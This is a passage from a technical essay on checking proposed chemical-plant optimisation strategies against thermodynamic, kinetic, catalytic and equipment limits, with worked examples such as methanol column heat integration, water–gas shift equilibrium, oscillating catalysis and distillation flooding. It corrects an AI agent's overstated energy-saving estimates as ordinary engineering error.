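McGovern and Lienhard apply the second law to a whole technology. In forward osmosis, water first passes from seawater into a more concentrated "draw" solution, and a second process then extracts fresh water from that solution. The first step needs little pressure, which made the idea popular, and 17 of the 20 most cited articles on forward osmosis discussed seawater desalination. But the draw solution has a higher osmotic pressure than seawater, so the minimum work of the second step rises in proportion. With a draw pressure about 1.5 times that of seawater, and equal efficiency in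 both technologies, they calculate that forward osmosis needs 3.58 kWh per cubic metre and reverse osmosis 3.00. The comparison favours forward osmosis, because its figure assumes almost no pretreatment while the reverse osmosis figure includes a second pass through membranes. Forward osmosis could still match reverse osmosis on energy, but only if its second step were far more efficient than reverse osmosis.

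An efficiency measured against the least work depends on how the least work is defined, just as a condensing boiler's efficiency depends on which heating value is used. Lienhard gives 25–35% for typical large seawater desalination plants, while McGovern and Lienhard give about 42% for a single-stage system. Much of the difference arises because Lienhard divides the least work at almost zero recovery by the work supplied, while McGovern and Lienhard use the least work at 50% recovery. For a system that uses 2.5 kWh per cubic metre, the two definitions give about 31% and 42%.

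### Heat at the wrong temperature

Liang and colleagues did not believe their agent's claim that heat integration could save 20–40% of the methanol column's energy, but they gave no calculation. The simulator's numbers are enough to test the claim.

The column's condenser removes 10,091 kW of heat and its reboiler needs 10,500 kW. An energy balance would therefore let the condensing vapour supply 96% of the reboiler's heat. But pure methanol condenses at 64.7 °C at atmospheric pressure, and the column's top product, which is 84% methanol, condenses only a few degrees higher. The reboiler boils nearly pure water at about 100 °C. Suppose all the condenser's heat left the vapour at 65 °C (338 K) and entered the water at 100 °C (373 K). The entropy generated would be:

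10,091/373 − 10,091/338 = −2.8 kW/K

The result is negative, so the exchange is impossible with a heat exchanger of any size. The vapour also cannot preheat the feed, because the feed already arrives at 78 °C.

The bottom product can preheat the feed because it leaves at about 100 °C. About 4.7 kg of water leaves the bottom every second, and cooling it by one degree releases roughly 20 kW. It can cool no further than 78 °C, the temperature of the incoming feed, so it can give up about 430 kW. If each kilowatt recovered saves a kilowatt in the reboiler, the saving is 4.1%. That is within the 2–5% that Liang and colleagues expected and far below the agent's 15–25%.

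To save 15%, the water would have to cool to about 20 °C while heating a feed that is already at 78 °C. To save 25%, it would have to give up enough heat to freeze. The agent may have reproduced a figure typical of plants with a cold feed. If this feed arrived at 25 °C, the reboiler would have to supply more heat and the bottom product could give up over three times as much, so the saving would be around 12%. The idea is sound, and Liang and colleagues graded it "Very Good", but the claimed percentage is too high.

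### Pinch targets

Most plants have many streams to heat and cool, and checking each pair would take a long time. Pinch analysis finds the least external heating for the whole set without designing a single exchanger:

1. List every stream that needs cooling and every stream that needs heating, with its heat flow and its temperatures.
2. Choose the smallest temperature difference to allow between a stream that gives up heat and one that receives it.
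3. Divide the temperature range into intervals and calculate the surplus or shortfall of heat in each. Add the chosen difference to the temperatures of the streams that need heating, so that heat within an interval can always flow.
4. Start at the hottest interval and pass any surplus down to cooler ones, never up.
5. Find the largest shortfall that builds up on the way down. This is the heating target, the least heat that must come from outside. The temperature at which it occurs is the pinch.

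If the methanol column's heat exchanger needs a minimum temperature difference of 10 °C, heat below 88 °C can't be used, since the coldest stream that needs heat starts at 78 °C. The bottom product can then supply about 235 kW, and the saving is 2.2%. The 4.1% saving above requires a difference of zero, which would take an infinitely large exchanger. A reviewer checking what is physically possible should still use zero, because the 10 °C minimum is based on equipment cost, and a good strategy might use an exchanger that works with 5 °C.

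The target also depends on which streams are listed. This column cannot use the condenser's 10,091 kW of heat, but a neighbouring unit with a cold stream could, and an optimiser covering the whole site might find that exchange. The saving would then appear as lower steam consumption in the neighbouring unit.

### When work changes the verdict

Pinch targets hold only if the streams stay at their listed temperatures and pressures, and a heat pump changes both. If a compressor raises the pressure of the vapour from the top of the column to about 4.8 bar, the methanol condenses near 110 °C and can boil the water in the reboiler.

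Supplying 10,500 kW at 110 °C with heat taken in at 65 °C requires at least 10,500 × (383 − 338)/383, or about 1,230 kW of work. A real machine that needed twice the ideal work would use about 2.5 MW of electricity and replace almost all of the steam. A saving of 20–40% would then be believable. Whether it is worthwhile depends on the prices of electricity and the compressor. An objective that counted only steam would show a saving of nearly 100%.

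Raising the pressure of the whole column does not help in the same way. The agent suggested 150–200 kPa, on the grounds that a hotter condenser allows heat recovery. At 200 kPa, methanol condenses at about 83 °C and water boils at 120 °C, so the temperature gap between condenser and reboiler is slightly wider than at the lower pressure. However, the heat from the condenser would be easier to use elsewhere on the site.

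The agent's proposal of two columns at different pressures is more promising. Vapour from the high-pressure column heats the reboiler of the low-pressure one, so the same heat drives two separations and the steam requirement could fall by up to about half. The agent claimed a 40% reduction, which the second law allows, though Liang and colleagues think it is too high to achieve in practice. The agent had the direction of heat flow right, but their description connects the low-pressure condenser to the high-pressure reboiler, presumably by mistake, and that would send heat from cold to hot.

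Halving the steam also saves less than it appears to. If the low-pressure column stays at atmospheric pressure, the high-pressure column has to run at about 4.8 bar, where water boils at 150 °C. Each kilowatt of heat at 150 °C has about 1.5 times the exergy of one at 100 °C, so halving the heat cuts the exergy by only 27%. On a site that generates electricity from its steam before using it for heating, the 27% figure is the better guide to the value of the change.

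### Belousov's oscillating reaction

The second law is about as secure as anything in physics, but people can misapply it. Around 1950 the Soviet chemist Boris Belousov mixed bromate, citric acid and cerium ions while looking for a simple analogue of the Krebs cycle, the reactions by which cells oxidise their fuel. The solution alternated between yellow and colourless as the cerium switched between Ce⁴⁺ and Ce³⁺. According to Wooster Digital's *Boris Pavlovich Belousov*, a journal rejected his paper with the comment that the result violated the second law. Science in School (2025) describes this as one of the reasons for the rejection.

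The University of Stavanger says that Belousov could not publish the discovery until 1958, but Wooster Digital says his work was published in 1981. The earlier date probably refers to a short account and the later one to the original manuscript. William Bray had met the same disbelief after reporting in 1921 that the iodine concentration rose and fell in a solution of decomposing hydrogen peroxide. Other chemists blamed impurities.

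The objection is reasonable. At constant temperature and pressure, a closed mixture reacts in the direction that lowers its Gibbs free energy, G, and stops at equilibrium, where G is lowest. Unlike a swinging pendulum, a chemical reaction has no momentum to carry it past that point. If A turns into B and nothing else happens, the amount of A cannot fall below its equilibrium value and then recover, because G would have to rise.

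Belousov's flask contained a network of reactions. For a network, the free energy falls at the rate

−dG/dt = A₁v₁ + A₂v₂ + A₃v₃ + …

where v is the net rate of each reaction step and A is its driving force, the free energy released per unit of reaction. Each step runs in the direction of its own driving force, so no term is negative and G never rises. The equation places no such restriction on the concentration of a substance that one step makes and another consumes. Ce⁴⁺ is such a substance. So are bromide and the short-lived bromine compounds in the solution.

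Anatol Zhabotinsky, who took up the reaction in 1961, described the main parts of the mechanism in *Bromide as Inhibitor in an Oscillating Reaction* (1988). When the solution contains little bromide, bromate oxidises Ce³⁺ to Ce⁴⁺ in a step that speeds up because it makes more of an intermediate it needs. The yellow Ce⁴⁺ then reacts with brominated organic compounds, turning back into Ce³⁺ and releasing bromide. The bromide stops the first step, which starts again once other reactions have used up the bromide.

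A bucket on a pivot under a running tap behaves similarly. It fills, tips over and fills again, so the level in the bucket rises and falls, but all the water ends up lower than it began. In Belousov's flask, the bromate and the organic acid correspond to the water from the tap. The reaction consumes both throughout, and the oscillation has to stop before they are gone.

The second law held, but the assumption that every concentration must move steadily towards its final value was wrong. Measuring the bromate would have been a fair test. A sealed flask could return to an earlier colour with less bromate than before without violating the second law, but not if every concentration had returned to its earlier value while the flask gave off heat. The same distinction applies to a reactor whose product composition cycles under a proposed strategy. With a continuous feed, the composition can oscillate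 indefinitely, though this may not be desirable.

### Conversion beyond equilibrium

Engineers often check a predicted conversion against chemical equilibrium. The water–gas shift reaction, which industry uses to make hydrogen, is a convenient example:

CO + H₂O ⇌ CO₂ + H₂

When carbon monoxide and steam react to form carbon dioxide and hydrogen, the amounts of the four gases at equilibrium satisfy (CO₂ × H₂)/(CO × H₂O) = K, where the equilibrium constant K depends on temperature. At about 820 °C, K is 1. If equal amounts of carbon monoxide and steam enter and a fraction x reacts, then x²/(1 − x)² = 1, so x is 50%. A catalyst helps the mixture reach equilibrium sooner but doesn't change this percentage.

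The 50% limit depends on the feed. With twice as much steam as carbon monoxide, the equation becomes x²/((1 − x)(2 − x)) = 1, and 67% of the carbon monoxide can react. Removing a product as it forms also raises the conversion, and chemists have done this with membranes and carbon dioxide absorbents. Before rejecting a strategy for exceeding 50%, a reviewer should confirm that it uses equal amounts of steam and carbon monoxide and keeps all four gases together.

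Metcalfe, Ray and colleagues (2019), in *Overcoming chemical equilibrium limitations using a thermodynamically reversible chemical reactor*, exceeded 50% without excess steam, a membrane or an absorbent. They never mixed the reactants. Their reactor was a narrow quartz tube packed with 1.43 grams of an oxide of lanthanum, strontium and iron, which can take up and release oxygen without changing its crystal phase. It ran in two alternating half-cycles:

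1. Steam entered at one end. The solid took oxygen from it, and hydrogen left at the other end.
2. Carbon monoxide entered at the end where the hydrogen had left. It took oxygen back out of the solid, and carbon dioxide left at the end where the steam had entered.

Argon flowed through between the half-cycles. The gases always entered at opposite ends, so the steam end of the solid stayed rich in oxygen and the carbon monoxide end stayed poor in it. This gradient explains the high conversion. The steam last passes the solid that has lost the most oxygen, which can still take oxygen from a gas that is already mostly hydrogen. The carbon monoxide last passes the most oxygen-rich solid, which can still give oxygen to a gas that is mostly carbon dioxide.

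The oxide's variable oxygen content is essential. Metcalfe and colleagues show that an ordinary metal, which switches to and from its oxide at one fixed oxidising strength of the gas, can do no better than 50% at this temperature. A row of n such materials with different switching points could reach n/(n + 1), so 80% would take four. Because its oxygen content varies, their oxide behaves like a very long row of these materials.

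Performance was measured by K\*, the equilibrium ratio calculated from the average outlet compositions. In a mixed reactor, K\* cannot exceed the equilibrium constant K. K\* was also predicted with a model that assumed equilibrium between gas and solid at every point and had no adjustable parameters.

| Length of each half-cycle | Conversion of steam and carbon monoxide | Measured K\* | Predicted K\* |
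| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 48 seconds | over 80% | 28 | 41 |
| 60 seconds | over 75% | 14 | 13 |
| 120 seconds | barely over 50% | 1.4 | 1.35 |

Longer half-cycles move more oxygen and remove the gradient, so the advantage should shrink, and it did. X-ray measurements along the working reactor showed the gradient directly. An error in temperature could not explain the results, because the tube ranged from 790 to 820 °C and even at the cooler end K was only 1.12, which would raise the mixed limit to about 51%.

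The solid could have made the design appear to work by supplying oxygen of its own. It did supply oxygen at first, because Metcalfe and colleagues loaded it in an oxidised state, and early cycles converted a lot of carbon monoxide but less steam. They took the results above from later cycles, in which the two conversions agreed within the measurement uncertainty and the oxygen balance closed to within 97%. Once the cycle repeats, the solid ends each cycle in the state in which it began, so it supplies no net oxygen. Results from a shorter trial would have overstated the design's performance by including oxygen from the initial loading.

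A free-energy balance shows why the reactor obeys the second law. When K is 1, turning pure carbon monoxide and pure steam into pure carbon dioxide and pure hydrogen does not change the free energy, so even complete conversion needs no work if the streams stay separate. In a conventional reactor the gases mix, and by the time they reach 50% conversion their free energy has fallen by about 25 kJ for each mole of carbon monoxide fed. Separating the products later takes at least that much work. In the unmixed reactor at 80% conversion, the free energy still falls, as the second law requires, but only by about 9 kJ.

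The equilibrium constant was also correct, but the assumption that the reactants and products share one mixed stream was wrong. Other limits remain. The hydrogen stream cannot be more reducing than the carbon monoxide feed, and the carbon dioxide stream cannot be more oxidising than the steam. At higher temperatures, where the equilibrium constant is below 1, complete conversion to pure products would require an input of work.

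At 75–85% conversion, the hydrogen leaving one end of the reactor still contains steam, which is easy to condense, and the carbon dioxide leaving the other end still contains carbon monoxide, which is harder to remove. A summary by ESRF, the European synchrotron where the experiment ran, describes both products as pure, which is the aim of the design more than the measured result. Both feeds were 5% reactant in argon, so a plant that copied the experiment would also have to separate the argon. The reactor ran for 300 cycles without a measurable loss of performance, but at these cycle times that took hours or days, and an industrial reactor has to run for years.

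## Reaction rates and transport limits

Thermodynamics determines which changes are possible, but not how long they take. A mixture of hydrogen and oxygen can sit in a flask at room temperature for years without reacting, even though forming water releases a lot of free energy. In a continuous reactor, each molecule has only seconds or minutes to react before it leaves, and a rate check tests whether that is long enough. It can also show that a reaction would go too fast, releasing more heat than the cooling system can remove or turning too much of the feed into waste. The benzene simulation had no such check because it assumed 75% conversion at any temperature.

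### Doubling the flow through a reactor

In a first-order reaction, the reactant disappears at a rate proportional to its concentration. The constant of proportionality, k, is the rate constant. It depends on temperature through the Arrhenius law:

k = A e^(−E/RT)

T is the absolute temperature and R is the gas constant, 8.314 J/(mol·K). The activation energy E is the energy barrier the molecules must cross, and A is the value k would approach if there were no barrier. Engineers fit A and E to measurements.

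The residence time τ is the reactor's volume divided by the flow through it. In a long tube, where the liquid moves along without mixing backwards, the fraction converted is

X = 1 − e^(−kτ)

so a conversion X needs a residence time of ln(1/(1 − X))/k.

Suppose such a tube runs at 150 °C with a residence time of 10 minutes and converts 90% of its feed. Then k is ln(10)/10, or 0.23 per minute. An optimiser proposes to double the flow, keep the conversion at 90% and raise the temperature to 153 °C. Doubling the flow halves the residence time, so k has to double to 0.46. If E is 100 kJ/mol, the temperature this requires is:

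1/T₂ = 1/T₁ − (R ln 2)/E = 1/423 − (8.314 × 0.693)/100,000

T₂ = 434 K, or 161 °C

At 153 °C, k would rise by only 22% and the conversion would fall to about 76%, so the proposal fails. Uncertainty in E does not change this conclusion, because any value between 80 and 120 kJ/mol gives a required temperature between 159 and 163 °C. For three degrees to double k, E would have to be about 350 kJ/mol.

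A revised proposal at 161 °C would pass, but the extra heat would also speed up any side reactions. If a side reaction that turns some of the feed into waste has an activation energy of 150 kJ/mol, its rate would increase 2.8 times while the main reaction's rate only doubled. The plant would then make about 40% more waste per tonne of product.

In a stirred tank, the conversion is kτ/(1 + kτ). Reaching 90% requires kτ = 9, compared with 2.3 in the tube, but doubling the flow through the same tank still requires twice the k. But suppose a plant runs two identical stirred tanks side by side, each taking half the feed and converting 90%. If it connects them in series, it can process 2.08 times as much feed at the same temperature and overall conversion, because the first tank then converts only 68%, so its liquid contains more reactant and reacts faster. A reviewer who treated the two tanks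 as a single mixed reactor would calculate that k had to double, and would wrongly reject the strategy.

### Heat and mass transfer

A reactor also has to get rid of the heat it produces. The heat that passes through its walls is

Q = U × area × ΔT

where ΔT is the average temperature difference between the reacting liquid and the coolant, and U measures how easily heat crosses the wall. If the reaction in the tube gives off heat, twice the throughput means about twice the heat. With the same U, coolant that used to be 30 °C colder than the liquid would need to be 60 °C colder. Since the liquid is now at 161 °C, the coolant has to drop from 120 to about 101 °C. A strategy that leaves the coolant at 120 °C fails the check.

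Such a reactor is also harder to control. If the liquid got 10 °C hotter than intended, the reaction would speed up by about 87%, but the walls would remove only 17% more heat. The temperature could then keep climbing until most of the reactant was gone, which engineers call thermal runaway.

Mass transfer sets a ceiling when the reaction takes place on a solid catalyst, because the reactant has to reach the surface first. For a first-order reaction, the two steps combine like electrical resistances in series:

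1/k_observed = 1/k_surface + 1/k_transfer

Raising the temperature cannot increase the observed rate constant above k_transfer. If k_transfer in the example were 0.46 per minute, reaching the required 0.46 per minute would take an infinitely fast surface reaction. If k_transfer were 0.92 per minute, the surface reaction would have to run three times as fast, which requires 167 °C instead of 161 °C.

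Diffusion speeds up with temperature, though much less than most reactions do. Faster flow usually raises k_transfer, so the reviewer needs its value at the proposed flow. Pulsing the flow can also raise it. Bleeker, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure-pulsed flow triples mass transport in aqueous CO2 electrolysis*, report a threefold gain, so a k_transfer measured in steady flow may be too low for a strategy that uses pulsed flow.

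### Rate laws outside their fitted range

A rate check is most useful for catching predictions made at temperatures where nobody has measured the rate. Suppose a laboratory measured the rate constant k between 140 and 160 °C and reported an activation energy E of 100 ± 10 kJ/mol. At 161 °C the uncertainty hardly matters, because k is between 1.9 and 2.2 times its value at 150 °C. At 250 °C, k could be anywhere from 130 to 390 times that value.

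Even that range holds only if the same step still controls the rate. If k_transfer is 0.92 per minute, the observed rate constant cannot rise more than fourfold, whatever the fitted law predicts. At 250 °C the catalyst might also degrade, or another reaction might become dominant. An optimiser that can raise the temperature will tend to choose such temperatures, since the formula predicts a faster reaction with every degree. Surrogate models fitted to a narrow range have the same weakness.

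Because it depends on measurements, a rate check is weaker than a check against a conservation law. Carbon atoms balance whatever route a reaction takes, whereas a rate law describes one route over one range of conditions. A strategy that fails a rate check may be impossible, or it may use a route or conditions that the rate law does not cover. Catalysis is a good test because chemists have treated one of its upper limits on rate as close to a law of nature.

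### The Sabatier maximum

A solid catalyst binds molecules to its surface, where they react, and then releases the product. Chemists measure its speed as a turnover frequency, the number of product molecules each active site makes per second. Molecules react too slowly if the surface binds them too weakly, but if it binds them too strongly, the product is slow to leave and blocks the site. A graph of turnover frequency against binding strength therefore rises to a peak, called the Sabatier maximum, and then falls. Chemists call this graph a volcano curve.

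A better material could in principle escape this compromise by speeding up both steps. Jung, Pizzolitto and colleagues (2023) explain in *Programmable catalysis by support polarization* that this seldom happens because a surface change that stabilises the starting molecule usually also stabilises the product and the state between them. Dauenhauer, in *Finding a natural rhythm* (2024), calls the Sabatier limit a "theoretical maximum speed limit" that many important reactions have already reached.

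In *Principles of Dynamic Heterogeneous Catalysis*, Ardagh, Abdelrahman and Dauenhauer (2019) simulated a surface whose binding strength oscillates. They varied the binding energy by 0.1 to 3.0 electronvolts, at frequencies from one cycle every few hours to 100 billion per second. The average rate reached 1,000 to 10,000 times the Sabatier maximum. Large gains appeared when the oscillation was about as fast as the individual reaction steps, for example at 1,000 to 10 million cycles per second. *Dynamic Catalysis and Surface Resonance for Turnover Frequency Enhancement* reports that a square wave, which jumps between two values, gave the largest gain in simulations of a stirred tank.

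Suppose that with strong binding a site forms its product at a rate of 1,000 per second but releases it at only 1 per second, and that weak binding reverses these rates. Either setting, held steady, gives about 1 turnover per second. A binding energy halfway between them gives about 32 per second for each step and 16 turnovers per second overall, which is the Sabatier maximum for this site. Switching between the two extremes every millisecond gives about 230 turnovers per second, because the site fills quickly in one state and empties quickly in the other. Switching every half-second gives only about 2, because the site fills or empties within a few milliseconds and then does very little until the next switch.

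### Formic acid on a platinum wire

Gopeesingh, Ardagh and colleagues (2020), in *Resonance-Promoted Formic Acid Oxidation via Dynamic Electrocatalytic Modulation*, tested the idea by varying a voltage. They put a platinum wire in dilute formic acid at room temperature, where the acid reacts to give carbon dioxide:

HCOOH → CO₂ + 2H⁺ + 2e⁻

When the voltage was held constant, the turnover frequency was highest at 0.6 V, at about 1.0 per second. One route for oxidising formic acid on platinum has two steps that work best at different voltages. At low voltage, formic acid loses water and becomes carbon monoxide, which sticks to the platinum. At high voltage, the carbon monoxide oxidises and leaves as carbon dioxide. Below about 0.6 V this second step is negligible, so the carbon monoxide blocks the surface.

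The experimenters switched the wire between 0 and 0.8 V in a square wave, with equal time at each voltage, at frequencies from 0.001 to 1,000 Hz. The average turnover frequency peaked at 19.7 per second at 100 Hz, about 20 times the best steady rate and 45 times the steady rate at 0.8 V.

Current alone would have been poor evidence for this, because when the voltage changes, some of the current only charges the electrode's surface. Gopeesingh and colleagues therefore measured the carbon dioxide with a gas chromatograph. At steady voltages, they found 2.1 ± 0.1 electrons per molecule of carbon dioxide, close to the expected 2. To test whether the pulses had permanently altered the platinum, they measured the rate at a steady 0.8 V, pulsed the voltage at 0.1 Hz for about an hour, and returned to 0.8 V. The rate rose about tenfold during the pulsing and returned to its earlier level afterwards.

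The controls support the gain better than they support the proposed mechanism. A platinum site holds about one carbon monoxide molecule, so storing and releasing it can produce at most about one turnover per cycle. Canavan, Hopkins and colleagues (2025), in *Catalytic Resonance Theory*, simulated oscillating catalysts and likewise found turnover frequencies close to the applied frequency or well below it. At 100 Hz, the platinum wire is within this limit, at 0.2 turnovers per cycle. At 0.1 Hz, a tenfold gain over the steady rate at 0.8 V is roughly 4 turnovers per second, or 40 per cycle. A rough wire has more sites than a smooth one, but it would need about 40 times as many for this mechanism to explain that rate. Most of the carbon dioxide at 0.1 Hz probably came from another route, perhaps formic acid reacting directly on platinum that the last pulse had cleaned.

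If carbon monoxide forms only during the low-voltage half of each cycle, it has to form at 40 per second or more during that half to sustain the average of 20 per second at 100 Hz. Gopeesingh and colleagues cite typical rate constants of 1 to 10 per second, and one of 40 per second on a particular crystal face. They consider the frequencies consistent with their mechanism, but the rate would require nearly every site to perform as well as the best ones on record.

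### Replications and objections

Other laboratories have found similar gains with formic acid. *Accelerating Electro-oxidation Turnover Rates via Potential-Modulated Stimulation of Electrocatalytic Activity* (Román, Spivey and colleagues, 2020) reports an increase of about 30 times. The paper also notes that the steady current normally decays quickly as strongly bound molecules build up, so the size of the gain may depend on when the steady rate is measured. *Dynamic Promotion of Heterogeneous Catalysis By Oscillating Electric Potentials* (Huelsey and Yan, 2022), from Singapore, reports exceeding the Sabatier limit for the same reaction. A conference abstract, *Rate Enhanced and Energy-Efficient Electrocatalytic Oxidation of Formic Acid* (2023), also describes varying the voltage as a way to surpass the static Sabatier maximum.

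The main objection to what these experiments prove comes partly from Adam Holewinski, who worked on the study with the 30-fold gain. In *Dynamic electrocatalysis*, Baz, Lyons and Holewinski (2022) point out that changing the voltage changes the free energy of the whole reaction, whereas the 2019 simulations changed only how strongly the surface binds molecules. When they simulated an oscillating binding energy, they too got rates 10 to 100 times the best steady one. But when they simulated an oscillating voltage in a reaction whose steps run in sequence and each release an electron, the rate never exceeded the steady rate at the highest voltage.

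The choice of baseline can make pulsing look better than steady operation when it isn't. In one simulation, the pulsed rate was about 37 times the time-weighted average of the two steady rates, but no higher than the better of the two.

Formic acid does not fit that simple case, because it reacts by several routes and the step that forms carbon monoxide releases no electrons to the electrode. Baz and colleagues found that pulsing can outperform every steady voltage when a side reaction covers the surface with a blocking substance, though with some loss of energy efficiency. In the platinum experiment, passing electrons at 0.8 V instead of 0.6 V takes roughly a third more electrical energy per molecule of carbon dioxide if the other electrode stays near 0 V. The experiments therefore show that an oscillating voltage can outperform the best constant one, but they are weaker evidence for thousandfold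 gains from oscillating binding strength.

*Clarifying mechanisms and kinetics of programmable catalysis*, a later theory paper, also makes the original claim more specific by separating two mechanisms. Very fast switching can get around the Sabatier limit. Switching at intermediate frequencies only raises the limit, and a moderate binding strength is still best.

In their review *Grand Challenges and Opportunities in Stimulated Dynamic and Resonant Catalysis*, Monai, Albrecht and colleagues (2026) concluded that experimental evidence of resonance "remains scarce". The closest result to the theory may be a 2021 experiment they describe, in which an oscillating voltage hydrogenated ethylene at up to five times the best steady rate. The electric current could account for less than a twentieth of the product, so the voltage acted mostly by changing the surface rather than by driving the reaction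 directly.

Pulsed light has a more mixed record. The review reports a gain of about 30% for methanol on platinum at 3,500 pulses per second. It also cites a 1993 experiment on formate in which pulsing raised the yield by 500%, but elsewhere it says that later studies could not confirm the effect. Light heats a catalyst as well as exciting it, and Monai and colleagues list heating and mass transfer among the artefacts that are still hard to exclude. They add that most simulations assume the usual linear relation between a step's energy barrier and its reaction energy survives the oscillation, which may not be true. The Center for Programmable Energy Catalysis' *CPEC Publications* includes a 2026 preprint that claims, in its title, light-driven formic acid dehydrogenation beyond the Sabatier limit, and another on separating the effect of light from that of heating.

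The Sabatier maximum assumes that the surface's binding strength and coverage do not change with time. A reviewer can still apply it to a strategy that meets this condition. On the platinum wire, a claim of 5 turnovers per second at a constant 0.7 V would contradict the measured curve, but the same claim for a 100 Hz square wave would not.

For an oscillating strategy, the reviewer can check each step separately, using the rate constants that apply in each half of the cycle. On average, carbon monoxide cannot leave the surface faster than it forms, and storage on the surface can supply at most about one molecule per site per cycle. If the proposal exceeds either limit, it needs a different mechanism or a direct measurement of the product.

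## Equipment ratings and operating limits

A strategy can pass all the earlier checks and still exceed the limits of the pump, column or vessel it uses. Comparing a proposed value with an equipment limit takes seconds, but finding out where the limit came from takes longer. The limit's origin determines what happens if the process exceeds it and whether an engineer may change it.

| Kind of limit | Examples | Beyond the limit | Grounds for changing it |
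| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety limit | A vessel's design pressure, the capacity of its relief valve | Equipment may fail and injure people | A new calculation by the engineers responsible, before the plant changes anything |
| Performance limit | Flooding in a column, suction head at a pump | Equipment stops doing its job | A recalculation for the proposed conditions, or a cautious test |
| Convention | Nameplate capacity, the range that operators habitually use | Possibly nothing | The reason for the convention no longer applies |

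Safety limits can be hard to see in normal operation. A column's relief valve, for instance, has to be able to release all the vapour produced in an emergency, such as when the condenser loses its cooling water. A strategy that boils more liquid can raise that emergency flow above the valve's capacity without changing the pressure reading in normal operation.

A pump's suction head is the amount by which the pressure at its inlet exceeds the pressure at which the liquid would boil, expressed as a height of liquid. If it falls too low, bubbles form in the pump and collapse, which cuts the flow and erodes the metal. An optimiser might save boiler fuel by keeping an open tank of returned water at 95 °C instead of 80 °C. If the height of the water above the pump, minus friction losses, is one metre, this change reduces the available suction head from 6.7 to 2.8 metres, which is too little for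 a pump that needs 3 metres to work properly.

Limits set by convention are the most likely to cause a sound strategy to be rejected. In a live trial of one of DeepMind's cooling controllers, for example, some limits proved tighter than necessary. But a conventional limit may reflect a past accident or a purchase contract, and some are legally binding, such as a nuclear reactor's licensed power.

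### How much reflux a column can take

In most distillation columns, vapour rises through holes in a stack of trays while liquid flows across each tray and down to the next. If the vapour rises too fast, it carries droplets up with it and holds liquid back, and the column floods. Engineers estimate the flooding velocity with a form of the Souders–Brown equation:

U = C × (σ/20)^0.2 × √((ρL − ρV)/ρV)

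Here ρL and ρV are the densities of liquid and vapour, and σ is the liquid's surface tension in millinewtons per metre. The square root comes from balancing a droplet's weight, which depends on the difference in density, against the upward drag on it, which depends on the vapour's density and the square of the vapour's speed. C comes from measurements on real columns and depends mainly on tray spacing.

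NPTEL's *Process Design of Mass Transfer Column*, from an Indian programme of engineering courses, designs a column to separate acetone from water. At the top, ρL is 744 kg/m³, ρV is 2.08 kg/m³, σ is 20 and C is 0.12 m/s, so the vapour floods the column at 2.26 m/s. The column makes 346 kmol of product an hour at a reflux ratio R of 1.675. The vapour flow is the product flow times 1 + R, because the condenser supplies both the product and the reflux. Dividing the volumetric vapour flow by the open area of 4.07 m² gives a velocity of 1.72 m/s.

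Suppose an optimiser proposes a reflux ratio of 3 to make purer acetone at the same rate.

| Reflux ratio | Vapour flow (kmol/h) | Vapour velocity (m/s) | Share of flooding velocity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.675 (design) | 926 | 1.72 | 76% |
| 2.0 | 1,039 | 1.93 | 85% |
| 2.5 | 1,212 | 2.25 | 99% |
| 3.0 (proposed) | 1,385 | 2.57 | 114% |

The proposal fails. To run at a reflux ratio of 3 and stay at 80% of flooding, the plant would have to cut its feed and product by about 30%. A simulator that assumes perfectly efficient trays of unlimited width would not show this, because in that model more reflux always gives purer product. By contrast, the 6.1% rise in reboiler duty at the methanol column means about 6% more vapour at the bottom, which any column running below about 94% of flooding could carry.

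The equation is fitted to experimental data, so a proposal to run at 99% of flooding is neither clearly safe nor clearly impossible. NPTEL gives the usual design velocity as 80–85% of flooding, or 75% or less for liquids that foam, but these margins are conventions. AIChE's *Finding the Capacity of a Distillation Column* (2021) explains that a column's capacity depends on which criterion the engineer chooses, such as pressure drop, useful efficiency or the flood point.

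Performance starts to fall well before the flood point. NPTEL calculates that at 76% of flooding, droplets carried upwards reduce the efficiency of the top trays from 60% to 57%. With more vapour, according to *Optimize Distillation Columns* (Chemical Engineering Progress, 2000), a column can reach "operational" flood, in which all the liquid still leaves at the bottom but separation is poor or unstable. In hydraulic flood, the channels that take liquid down from tray to tray fill up, and liquid accumulates in the column. The article also recommends accepting droplet carry-over of about 0.2 kg of liquid per kilogram of vapour where height is limited and the channels can handle it. That is more than twice the carry-over usually considered desirable for NPTEL's column, so a reviewer who enforced the usual figure could reject a sound design.

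Vapour flow also has a lower limit, which matters for strategies that save steam by boiling less. If the vapour is too slow, liquid leaks through the holes in the trays. According to NPTEL, the top section starts to leak when the vapour velocity through the holes falls to 12.6 m/s. At 70% of the column's design flow, the velocity there is 10 m/s. Only the bottom section stays above its limit at that flow, although NPTEL concludes that both do. By NPTEL's figures, the top trays start to leak when the flow falls to about 88% of design. The leak may do little harm, because Chemical Engineering Progress reports that leakage doesn't substantially reduce efficiency while the Froude number, a ratio of vapour momentum to liquid depth, is at least 0.5. At 70% flow it is about 0.7.

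An optimiser could also avoid flooding by raising the pressure. Denser vapour has a lower flooding velocity, but it takes up less space, so the column can carry more of it. At twice atmospheric pressure, the proposed reflux ratio of 3 would put the column at roughly 90% of flooding. The strategy would then come close to meeting the performance limit, but the vessel would need a high enough design pressure, and the relief valve would have to handle nearly 50% more vapour than in the original design.

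### Gains past a limit and wear inside it

Checks against equipment limits reveal gains that exist only because the optimiser did not include a limit. Surrogate models are prone to predicting such gains. For example, operators avoid flooding their columns, so plant records contain few examples of flooding, and a model fitted to those records will predict that more reflux keeps improving purity even beyond the point where the real column floods.

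Operating limits usually don't account for wear, because they apply to conditions at each moment, while damage accumulates over time. Suppose a vessel was designed for 10,000 swings between low and full pressure. At one swing a day, it would last 27 years. If an optimiser found that swinging the pressure every hour improved the yield, the vessel would reach 10,000 swings in 14 months, even with every pressure reading inside the limit. The same problem affects motors that start too often and valves that never stop moving. A reviewer can catch it by limiting the total, such as the number of pressure swings per year, and by comparing the strategy's total with the plant's current one.

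### Power lines and the weather

Fixed ratings usually assume unfavourable conditions, so they can reject a strategy that would be safe on the day. Overhead power lines are a well-documented example. Current heats a line, and a hot line expands and sags towards whatever is below it. The line reaches a steady temperature when the heat it gains equals the heat it loses:

I²R + heat from the sun = heat lost to the air + heat radiated

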